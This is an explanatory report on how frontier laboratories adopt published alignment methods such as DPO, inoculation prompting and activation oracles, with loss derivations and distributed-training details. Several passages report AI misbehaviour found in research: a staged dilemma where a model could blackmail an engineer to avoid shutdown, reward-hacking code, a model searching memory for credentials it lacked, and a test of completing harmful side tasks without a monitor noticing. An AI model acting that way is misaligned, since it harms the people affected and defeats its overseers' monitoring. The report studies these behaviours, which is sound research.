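# Why frontier AI laboratories reimplement published alignment methods instead of reusing research code

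## Reuse, porting and reimplementation: the terms and the software involved

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make an AI model behave as people want. Researchers usually publish one as a paper with a code repository, after testing it on models that fit on a few processors. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the largest and most capable models, adopt some of these methods. Their engineers are usually said to reimplement the method in the company's own training software instead of running the published code, which takes time and risks mistakes. Why would they do that when working code is free to download, and how much of the method's published benefit remains afterwards?

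The premise that frontier laboratories reimplement published methods needs testing, because they disclose little about their training software. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the leading research as "often hidden within large technology companies". The nearest thing to a general statement comes from computer vision, where *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (Jiang, Banna and colleagues, 2023) states that many engineering organizations reimplement and extend neural networks from the research community. Its evidence comes from 27 open-source projects, a handful of interviews and a student team, so it doesn't show how many companies do this. It also defines "reengineering" as reusing, replicating, adapting or enhancing an existing model. That definition covers both running the researchers' code unchanged and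 rewriting it from scratch, so testing the premise requires narrower terms.

### The parts of a method, and three ways to take it over

One example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

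A laboratory can adopt any part of what Rafailov and colleagues published and leave the rest. They published the idea that a language model can serve as its own reward model, along with a loss function (the number that training tries to lower) and code. The data for one experiment were 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in a pair of answers with a human preference between them. The settings include a batch size of 64, an optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights) called RMSprop, and a learning rate that climbs to one millionth over 150 steps. For evaluation, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with reference answers under a fixed prompt. A laboratory with its own preference data and tests may want little beyond the idea and the loss, and it may change even those, as Meta did when it used DPO for Llama 3.

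For the code, three terms cover the options:

- Reuse means running research code as a component, with few or no changes. Research code is the software released with a paper, written mainly to produce that paper's results.
- A port translates existing code to another framework or machine and keeps its structure.
- Reimplementation means writing the method again from its description, with or without a look at the original code.

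Engineers can use research code in two ways. They can import it as a dependency, so that their program calls it every time it runs and takes on its bugs, its updates and its own dependencies. Or they can read it as a specification, to settle details that the paper leaves out, and then write their own version. The second is not reuse in the sense above, even if the team studies every line of the repository.

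DPO's short history has examples of most of these. The README of *dr dpo*, a repository for a later variant of the method, repeats whole sentences from the README of a DPO reference implementation and lists the same file names. This suggests that researchers copied and edited the earlier code, although the wording alone does not prove it. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, begins the file in *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss* with a comment that it is based on the DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The imports below the comment include PyTorch, the library the file is written in, but nothing from TRL. PyTorch's documentation for its own DPO loss has a similar note, with a link to one line in a fixed version of TRL's code. "Based on" could describe a close copy or a fresh version checked against the old one, so these two cases lie between port and reimplementation.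 Neither Cerebras nor the PyTorch project is a frontier laboratory, so the notes are evidence only that engineers elsewhere treat existing code as a specification.

Many teams have a third option besides reimplementing a method or reusing its research code, which is to depend on somebody else's reimplementation. Hugging Face's TRL library provides one for DPO. The quick-start script on its *DPO Trainer* page imports the trainer, names a model and a dataset, and starts training in a few lines. The page credits the code to Kashif Rasul and, for a later restructuring, to Quentin Gallouédec, neither of whom co-wrote the DPO paper. Someone who imports TRL therefore reuses a maintained library, not the research code. TRL also defaults to the AdamW optimizer, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, so users have to change the settings to match the paper's.

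### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward $r$ of the model's answers without letting the model drift too far from a reference model. The optimal solution to that problem has a known form. Rearranged, it expresses the reward through the optimal model $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt $x$, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it with the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. What remains depends only on each answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the same logarithm under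 the reference model:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With that shorthand the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model from before DPO began. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model assigns to the whole answer, so its logarithm is a sum over the answer's tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes). The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\beta$ sets how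 strongly the model in training is kept close to the reference model. All logarithms are natural.

For example, if training has made the preferred answer in a pair more likely than it was under the reference model, with a log-ratio of +0.5, and the rejected answer less likely, with a log-ratio of −0.3, the difference is 0.8. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.08, $\sigma(0.08)$ is about 0.520, and the loss is $-\log 0.520$, or about 0.654. At the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

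Anyone writing DPO from scratch can check their code against that starting value, but the test is weak. An engineer who swapped the two answers by mistake would also see 0.693 at the first step, and would then get 0.734 for the pair above. Code that averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, instead of summing them as DPO does, would pass too. If both answers had 50 tokens, averaging would shrink the difference of 0.8 to 0.016, and the pair would barely train the model at $\beta = 0.1$. This mistake is easy to make partly because averaging is a legitimate choice in other methods, including a variant called SimPO.

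The PyTorch function that Rafailov and colleagues print for the loss has seven statements. Its inputs are the summed log-probabilities of whole answers under the model and under the reference, so it contains no code for running a large model, splitting it across processors or feeding it data. Lambert notes that the loss fits standard training software because the forward pass, the computation that turns text into probabilities, already collects what the loss needs, and only the reference model has to be added. Programs that use the same loss can handle the reference model quite differently. The simplest code runs both models side by side. The Allen Institute for AI's page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes a version that first computes the reference log-probabilities for the whole dataset, stores them and then removes the reference model from memory. According to Lambert, this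 halves peak memory use.

An engineer can rewrite the seven statements of the DPO loss in an afternoon, so importing a repository for them would be odd. Whatever makes reuse hard must be in the surrounding software.

### Small setups and large training stacks

The GitHub repository *direct preference optimization*, which contains a reference implementation of DPO, is a fair example of academic software. The code uses PyTorch and accepts language models in Hugging Face's format. The worked example in its README trains Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on one machine with four Nvidia A100 processors. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate good answers and takes about an hour and a half. DPO takes another two and three-quarter hours.

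A frontier laboratory trains models on thousands of processors using a training stack, the connected software that loads data, splits a model across processors, updates it and saves it. One well-known family of stacks builds on Megatron, Nvidia's PyTorch-based software for splitting very large models. Another uses JAX, a Google library that compiles numerical programs to run across many processors at once. Methods such as RLHF, which train on answers the model has just written, usually add a separate engine for generating text quickly. Smaller projects do this too. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trains with DeepSpeed and generates text for reinforcement learning with vLLM. The two programs may compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens from the same weights, a problem known as training-inference mismatch. Standard DPO avoids this problem because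 it trains on answers collected beforehand.

Parallelism, the division of training over processors, comes in four main kinds:

- Data parallelism gives each processor a different share of the training batch. The processors then combine their gradients, the calculated directions in which to change the weights.
- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so that several processors compute parts of the same layer together.
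- Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a consecutive group of layers and passes the work down the line.
- Expert parallelism applies to models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, of which each token uses only a few. Different processors hold different experts.

Large runs combine several of these. The DPO repository offers three modes, which only partly match the list. The basic mode puts the first layers on one processor and the later layers on the next. Only one processor works at a time, so this adds memory but not speed. The recommended mode for several processors is a form of data parallelism in which each processor stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. The third mode is tensor parallelism, which the README describes as experimental. None of the modes splits a model by experts. Generating text may be very slow in the second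 and third modes, according to the README.

Processors rarely handle a whole batch at once. Instead, the software splits the batch into microbatches and combines their gradients before updating the model. In the Pythia example, four processors work through a batch of 64 pairs in two rounds, so each processor handles eight pairs at a time.

The other basic property of a stack is precision, the number format used in a calculation. The format determines how large a number can get and how coarsely the computer rounds it.

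| Format | Bits | Largest value | Step between neighbouring numbers near 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000015 |
| FP16 | 16 | 65,504 | 0.125 |
| BF16 | 16 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 |

BF16 has the range of FP32 at half the memory, but it rounds more coarsely. The last column matters for DPO because the log-probability of a whole answer can easily be around −200. Suppose the preferred answer in the example above scores −200.2 under the model and −200.7 under the reference, and the rejected answer scores −180.9 and −180.6. A program that stored these four sums in BF16 would round them to −200, −201, −181 and −181. The log-ratios would then be +1 and 0 instead of +0.5 and −0.3, and the loss would be 0.644 instead of 0.654. Careful programmers avoid this by keeping such sums in FP32 even when the rest of the model runs in BF16, which is a form of mixed precision.

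Default numerical precision differs as well. According to the README, BF16 mixed precision usually speeds up training by about 50% and is the only 16-bit format tested. TRL loads models in FP32 by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

### Retained effect

To ask how much of a method survives the move to a new stack, one needs a measure. Retained effect is the method's gain over a baseline in the new setting, divided by its gain in the original paper:

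$$R = \frac{\text{method}_{\text{new}} - \text{baseline}_{\text{new}}}{\text{method}_{\text{paper}} - \text{baseline}_{\text{paper}}}$$

A value of 1 means the full gain carried over, 0 means none of it did, and a negative value means the method did harm. The ratio is close to meaningless without a stated metric, baseline, model size and noise floor.

The retained effect can vary widely with the metric alone. Rafailov and colleagues had judges compare summaries from several models with those of one fixed competitor. Human judges preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time and the supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, a gain of 15 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was 20 points under one prompt and 22 under another that also included concision as a criterion. A reimplementation that gains 12 points would therefore have a retained effect of 0.80, 0.60 or 0.55, depending on which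 of the three gains is the denominator.

The baseline matters just as much, as Li's experiments show. He trained the open Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using a single codebase for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO beat the starting model by 17.9 points but scored 5.3 points below plain supervised fine-tuning. At 7 billion, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 7.4 points, although at that size Li trained only small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. This is a single-author preprint about mathematics, so it is weak evidence of how DPO affects helpfulness or safety. But it does show that a laboratory could reimplement a method perfectly and still find a different gain on a larger model.

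The noise floor is the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the data. Li ran DPO twice at 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. The score rose from 10.69% to 16.45% in one run and to 12.43% in the other, so the first gain was more than three times the second. In his earlier runs at 1.5 billion parameters, three seeds had all given exactly 51.18%, because the component that shuffled the data did not use the seed and every run trained on the same examples in the same order. With that bug fixed, the mean fell to 49.08% and the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.61 points.

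Noise in the original paper also matters because it affects the denominator. Rafailov and colleagues don't report how much the win rates above vary across seeds, so their table doesn't show how far the 15 points would move if they trained the same models again.

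## What the laboratories' own documents show

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is one of the most detailed accounts of a large developer adopting an outside alignment method. To train its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters, Meta took DPO from Rafailov and colleagues' paper and changed the loss in two ways.

In one change to DPO, Meta's engineers left formatting tokens, the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends, out of the loss. These tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO trains the model to make them more likely and less likely at once. The engineers had seen models repeat the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and they suspected that this conflict was the cause.

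Meta also added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely. DPO alone doesn't guarantee this, because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.3 give the same loss as −1.2 and −2.0, even though the second pair means the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. According to Meta, the extra term prevents that decline and helps the model keep to the right format.

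Meta adds a negative log-likelihood term, weighted by 0.2, to the DPO loss and describes it as similar to one in a 2024 paper by Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. That paper averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens, which someone reimplementing the method from Meta's description alone could miss. For a 200-token answer with a total log-probability of −200.2, the term is 0.2 with averaging and 40 without it, compared with a DPO loss of about 0.65.

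Meta modified the DPO method, but it does not state whether its engineers started from the code that Rafailov and colleagues released. The two changes don't show that Meta reimplemented the loss, because an engineer could make both without editing any of the seven statements in the published loss function. The engineer would drop the formatting tokens while computing the log-probabilities that go into the function, and add the extra term to its output. The software around the loss was almost certainly Meta's own, since Meta split the model over its processors in ways that the DPO repository doesn't support.

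### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

Later documents often name a method without giving further detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists two techniques used after pretraining, RLHF and a version of it in which an AI model supplies the judgments. Each name covers many published variants, so the list can't link Claude to a particular paper or code repository.

Where developers go into detail, the method often comes from their own researchers, so there was no outside code to reuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes safe completions, an OpenAI method that trains the model to keep its answer safe instead of simply refusing or complying. Google DeepMind's report on its open Gemma 3 models (March 2025) lists improved versions of three reinforcement learning methods, all from Google DeepMind papers. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (May 2025) is closer to the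 Llama case. Alibaba trained the model's reasoning with GRPO, an algorithm from its competitor DeepSeek that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The citation identifies the algorithm's source but not whose software ran it.

Anthropic's staff have disclosed more about data than about code. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well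 with 3 million tokens as the staged dilemmas did with about 85 million.

In this work the gains came from the content of the training examples. The misbehaviour rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the data pipeline step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. To use the method, another laboratory would need the prompts and a strong model to write the data, but could keep its own training software. According to the post, one of the techniques, training on documents written by an AI model, resembles a method from Anthropic's earlier research.

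The post also names the products trained on a particular dataset, which is rare. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also works by changing the training data. Suppose many solutions in a set of programming examples cheat by returning the one value that the visible test expects. The trainer adds a request for that kind of cheating to every prompt, trains on the edited examples, and leaves the request out when people use the model. The proposed explanation is that a model that already cheats when asked has little to learn from more examples of it, so training puts less pressure on the model to cheat by default.

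Two groups published the idea in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) named it in *Inoculation Prompting*. They list affiliations with the Center on Long-Term Risk, University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, but none with a frontier laboratory. They tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by sending edited data to the company's public fine-tuning service, so OpenAI's engineers didn't have to reuse, port or rewrite anything. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code removed most of the misbehaviour on unrelated questions that training on those examples otherwise causes.

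The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), was partly inside Anthropic. Its two lead authors were Anthropic fellows, and Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks worked at Anthropic. The other seven came from the safety research organization Redwood Research, from Constellation, and from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), a fellowship programme. Their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on small open models, and they released their code. In one experiment they trained Qwen 2 7B, a base model, only on cheating solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly than it had before training. They announced the work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 16 October 2025 and credited Tan's group with concurrent work and with the name.

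Anthropic therefore had the method by the day of publication, but this doesn't show that it trained Claude with it. The announcement covers only supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning left to future work, and Claude's training includes a good deal of reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues sketch a reinforcement learning version in which the model writes its answer under the ordinary prompt, and the software then swaps in the prompt with the added instruction before updating the weights. A laboratory would have to do real engineering to build this swap into its own training stack. Azarbal and colleagues tried the approach in reinforcement learning at about the same time and reported less cheating.

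Copying an instruction doesn't guarantee the same result either. In an experiment on flattery with a 2-billion-parameter model, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution were correct worked much worse than telling it to "behave" that way. A follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1 with eight random seeds. The models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. A laboratory that adopted the method would need to search for wording that suits its own models and test those models under many prompts.

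### Activation oracles and activation verbalizers

The forum post *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* gives a more optimistic account of how outside work reaches the laboratories. Its main example is the activation verbalizer, a tool that Anthropic used to examine its Claude Mythos Preview model before release. The author traces the tool to a paper on activation oracles dated 17 December 2025 and concludes that a good technique might reach the most advanced models within weeks of publication. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April 2026, about 16 weeks after the paper.

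Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads and writes text. An activation oracle is a second copy of the model, trained to take those numbers as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The method inspects a model and doesn't change its behaviour, so it belongs to alignment research in a wider sense than DPO does. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on LatentQA, a 2024 method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added the activations under study at those positions:

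$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the activation taken from the model under study, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ so that activations from different sources have the same strength.

The method came partly from inside Anthropic. Adam Karvonen, who led the project, did the work as a MATS fellow and was also affiliated with Truthful AI, a research group. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic. Samuel Marks supervised the project with Owain Evans of Truthful AI, and Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong implemented every experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic's staff therefore had the method running on Claude before the paper was published.

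An appendix lists how their version differs from the one for open models. It is the closest thing in these documents to a side-by-side record of a laboratory's own implementation:

| | Open models | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How activations enter the oracle | Added after the second layer, at matched strength | Replace the oracle's own activation at the first layer, scaled by a constant |
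| Weights that training changes | Small add-on matrices | All weights |
| Layers that supply activations | Three, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth | One middle layer |
| Text-prediction exercise | Earlier and later tokens | Earlier tokens only |
| Prompt and placeholders | Layer number, then question marks as placeholders | A different format |

The first row suggests that the Anthropic engineers did not simply port the open code. LatentQA replaced activations, but Karvonen and colleagues gave up that approach for the open models because activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. The Claude version kept the older approach and the earlier layer. The two versions may have branched off before the open one took its final form, or the engineers may have written theirs separately, but the appendix does not show which.

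The results differed too. In one test, the researchers taught a model facts about invented people, then asked the oracle for those facts when the model had read only a person's name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture of training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the full mixture did no better than narrower ones, within the margin of error. The benefit of varied data, one of the paper's main findings, therefore did not carry over to Claude on this test. Karvonen and colleagues say the cause could be how Claude stored the facts or how its oracles were trained, but the setups differed in too many ways to tell which. The Claude oracles were also more sensitive to the learning rate.

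A team working from the paper alone would also face inconsistent limits for the text-prediction exercise. In the main text, the exercise uses up to 20 activations and requires predicting up to 20 tokens, but in the appendix both limits are 50. Checking the released code could settle which is right.

According to the later Mythos card, Anthropic had already used the technique in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026), under the name "activation oracle". Anthropic renamed it "activation verbalizer" in the Mythos card to distinguish its own unsupervised training from the supervised approach of Karvonen's group. But about 600,000 of the group's million training examples were self-supervised, meaning that the oracle predicted nearby text without human labels. The tools do differ in use, because a verbalizer summarizes the activation at a single token without being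 asked a question.

Anthropic used the verbalizer to examine Mythos Preview's behavior. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them, and the verbalizer's summary described an attempt to extract secrets. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details. The card leaves the training procedure to a later publication and does not identify whose code the engineers started from. Some of the same people probably continued the work. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a 2026 paper with Fraser-Taliente as first author among attempts to train models to explain internal activity in ordinary language.

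The forum post's other examples, emotion vectors and persona vectors, are even weaker examples of a method moving from an outside group to a laboratory, because Anthropic describes both as its own earlier work. Emotion vectors are directions in a model's activations linked to emotions, and persona vectors are directions linked to character traits. The post dates the emotion paper to 9 April 2026, but the system card that cites the paper is dated two days earlier, so the post's date may be wrong.

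### People who carry methods

Samuel Marks is an author of the activation oracle paper, the Anthropic group's inoculation paper and *Teaching Claude Why*. He also co-wrote the benchmark of secret-keeping models on which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles. Anthropic's own fellowship programme supported the inoculation work, and the MATS fellowship brought Karvonen together with supervisors from Truthful AI and Anthropic. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* also credits fellowships, and reports that many of the people involved went on to collaborate with laboratories or join them. It doesn't name any of them, so the evidence that hiring played a part remains anecdotal.

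These links matter for code because a co-author knows what a paper leaves out, such as which settings failed and which details don't matter. When engineers can ask that co-author, rewriting the method is easier and safer, and the public repository is less useful. This is an inference from the author lists, since none of the documents describes how the engineers divided their time between reading code and asking colleagues.

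Researchers can bring their code to a new project as well as their ideas. For one of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues took an auditing program that Minder and colleagues had released and replaced one of its tools with an activation oracle. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, who had both worked on the original program, co-authored the new paper and did that part themselves. For the test on invented people, the team made its own dataset from the published description because the original wasn't public.

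### Outside software that laboratories run directly

Laboratories do use outside software. OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it would standardize its research on PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) had developed. DeepSeek wrote in April 2025 that its training framework relied on PyTorch and that it had built its inference engine, which generates the text, on vLLM. Its engineers had copied an early version of vLLM more than a year before, and the copy had gradually become a separate codebase, so heavily customized for DeepSeek's own models that they found it hard to release.

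PyTorch and vLLM have maintainers, many users and a purpose that doesn't depend on any one experiment. Other users will probably find a fault in either before a given laboratory does, and adopting one saves a laboratory years of work. A paper's repository usually has few of these advantages, and the part a laboratory wants may be short enough to rewrite, as with DPO. Licence and security rules, including Google's rules on outside code, apply to both kinds of software.

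Evaluation tools are different because laboratories can compare scores only if they use the same tests. Anthropic, for example, reports Claude Opus 4.5's results on public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software, and OSWorld, which tests computer use. Evaluations also depend less on the training stack. An evaluation can send text to a finished model and read the reply, regardless of how the laboratory splits the weights across its processors.

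The Mythos card explicitly identifies the source of some test software that Anthropic reused with changes. Redwood Research had built LinuxBench, a set of tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and shared it privately rather than releasing it publicly. Anthropic adapted part of it into 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks and drew 200 of them at random. Mythos Preview, running without its extended reasoning, completed the side task in 69 of the 200.

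Anthropic made its own version of another test in the same card, an evaluation that Serrano and colleagues had published in March 2026. The evaluation measures whether a model can deliberately take an action very rarely, for instance in 1% of cases. Anthropic ran what it calls an internal replication, with 4,000 samples per setting, and included two settings of its own. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would act about 40 times. Claude Opus 4.5 acted 19 times when the prompt contained a random identifier, 14 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness, and never when it had no help. Anthropic reports that this roughly matches the original findings for that model. The evaluation went from publication to a frontier model's system card in less than six weeks, faster than the activation verbalizer did, and involved no training method.

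Nobody appears to have published a count of how often frontier laboratories reuse research code and how often they reimplement the method. Jiang and colleagues' study of computer vision is the closest, but it doesn't separate the two. A count based on the laboratories' own documents would include only a handful of cases and would favor methods that someone at the laboratory thought worth describing. Where these documents cover training methods developed elsewhere, including Meta's use of DPO and Alibaba's use of GRPO, the developers cite a paper but don't state where the code came from.

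## Moving a research script to a distributed training stack

Laboratories rarely publish the software that runs their alignment methods, but several large training stacks have detailed public documentation. That documentation is enough to work out what an engineer would have to change to run a single-machine DPO script on a much larger model. This section considers the move from the DPO repository's 2.8-billion-parameter example to a 70-billion-parameter model. The obstacles below are documented for public software and only inferred for the laboratories, whose own stacks may differ.

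### Memory

Mixed-precision training with Adam, the family of optimizers that includes AdamW, commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the BF16 weight that the model calculates with
- 2 bytes for the gradient
- 4 bytes for an FP32 copy of the weight, which receives the updates
- 8 bytes for two FP32 running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

At 16 bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 1,120 GB. DPO's frozen reference model has no gradients or running averages, so in BF16 it adds only 140 GB. The total of 1,260 GB would take sixteen processors with 80 GB each. The 2.8-billion-parameter model takes about 50 GB in total, which fits on one. The number of bytes per parameter varies between stacks. Meta accumulated gradients in FP32 when it trained Llama 3, which adds two bytes, and some stacks keep the running averages in BF16, which saves four.

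None of this includes activations, many of which have to stay in memory until the backward pass has used them to compute the gradients. NVIDIA's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) breaks down the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 685 billion parameters, on 256 processors. Without memory-saving measures, each processor would need 199.5 GB, including 131 GB for activations. An H100, the NVIDIA processor that many laboratories have used, has 80 GB. NVIDIA gets below that limit partly by discarding some activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, and partly by storing others in fewer bits or in the host computer's memory.

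*NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA toolkit that provides DPO, RLHF and other alignment methods on top of Megatron. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model with SteerLM, a method based on supervised fine-tuning, and needed at least 32 processors with 80 GB of memory each. That is 2,560 GB in total, more than twice the 1,120 GB calculated above, even though SteerLM's fine-tuning step has no reference model.

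The DPO repository's recommended mode could in principle spread 1,260 GB across enough machines, but a ported script has to work with every kind of parallelism in the new stack.

### Published layouts

Meta pretrained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. It used eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages to split the model into 128 parts, each with about 6.3 GB of BF16 weights. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, so it normally stays inside one server. Data parallelism ran 128 copies of the split model. To train on texts of 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which divided each text's tokens among 16 processors and reduced the number of copies to eight. Meta may have used a different layout for DPO.

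Layouts published in 2026 differ from earlier ones, mainly because most of the models are now mixtures of experts. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run that skipped tensor parallelism because the processors had enough memory without it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which covers a smaller NVIDIA model, is the most useful comparison for DPO because its layout is for supervised fine-tuning. The DeepSeek-V3 rows below come from NVIDIA's tuning tests, not DeepSeek's training run.

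| Training run | Processors | Tensor | Pipeline | Expert | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 8,192-token texts | 16,384 H100 | 8 | 16 | no experts | 1 |
| Llama 3 405B, 131,072-token texts | 16,384 H100 | 8 | 16 | no experts | 16 |
| A.X K1, pretraining | 1,024, later 1,536 H200 | 1 | 16 | 8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's tests | 1,024 H100 | 2 | 8 | 64 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's tests | 256 GB200 | 1 | 4 | 64 | – |
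| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, fine-tuning | 32–128 nodes of H100 | 2 | – | 32 | up to 16 |

A dash means the source gives no figure. In the DeepSeek-V3 tests, NVIDIA applied tensor parallelism only to the parts of the model outside the experts, so a single layer can mix two layouts.

NVIDIA halved the number of pipeline stages for the same model when it moved from the H100 to the GB200, which has more memory. Code written for one layout would therefore need changes with each new generation of hardware. Layout also greatly affects speed. In the A.X K1 tests, switching to the layout in the table raised throughput per processor by 174%, although limits in that cluster's network had slowed the original layout. A laboratory is unlikely to give up a tuned layout to suit a research script, so it has to change the script.

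### Log-probabilities when processors share the vocabulary

To score one token of an answer for DPO, a language model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

On a single processor this takes one line of code. Under tensor parallelism, each processor may hold the logits for only part of the vocabulary. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and eight processors, that would be 16,000 logits each. The simple solution is to copy all the logits to every processor, but for one text of 8,192 tokens they take up about 4.2 GB in FP32. Large stacks leave the logits in place and exchange a few totals instead:

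1. Each processor finds its largest logit, and the stack takes the largest of those, $m$. Subtracting $m$ from every logit prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged.
2. Each processor adds up $e^{z_j - m}$ over its own logits $z_j$, and the stack adds up these sums.
3. The processor that holds the target, meaning the token that actually comes next in the answer, supplies that token's logit. The others supply zero, so adding the contributions gives every processor the right value.

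If $V_k$ is the part of the vocabulary on processor $k$ and $t$ is the target token, the result is

$$\log p_t = z_t - m - \log \sum_k \sum_{j \in V_k} e^{z_j - m}$$

Suppose one processor holds the logits (2, 0), another holds (1, −1), and the target is the first token. The global maximum is 2. After each processor subtracts 2 from its logits, the exponentials sum to 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 on the first processor and 0.368 + 0.050 = 0.418 on the second, or 1.553 together. The target's log-probability is 2 − 2 − log 1.553 = −0.440, so its probability is 0.644.

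An unmodified script on the first processor would divide by the local sum and get 1/1.135, or 0.881. The second processor would make the same mistake, so the four probabilities would add up to 2 instead of 1. DPO's loss would still start at 0.693, because the model and its reference would begin with the same wrong log-probabilities, so checking it wouldn't catch the error.

The steps above appear in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.distributed.model_utils* (2025), part of a reinforcement learning library. According to comments in the file, NVIDIA took the three functions involved from specific lines of NeMo-Aligner, its own earlier stack, so this is documented reuse, but of in-house code. One function also shifts the targets by one position, because the logits at each position predict the next token. NVIDIA warns in a comment that programmers should pass in unshifted targets. A script that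 had already shifted them would compare each prediction with the token after the correct one.

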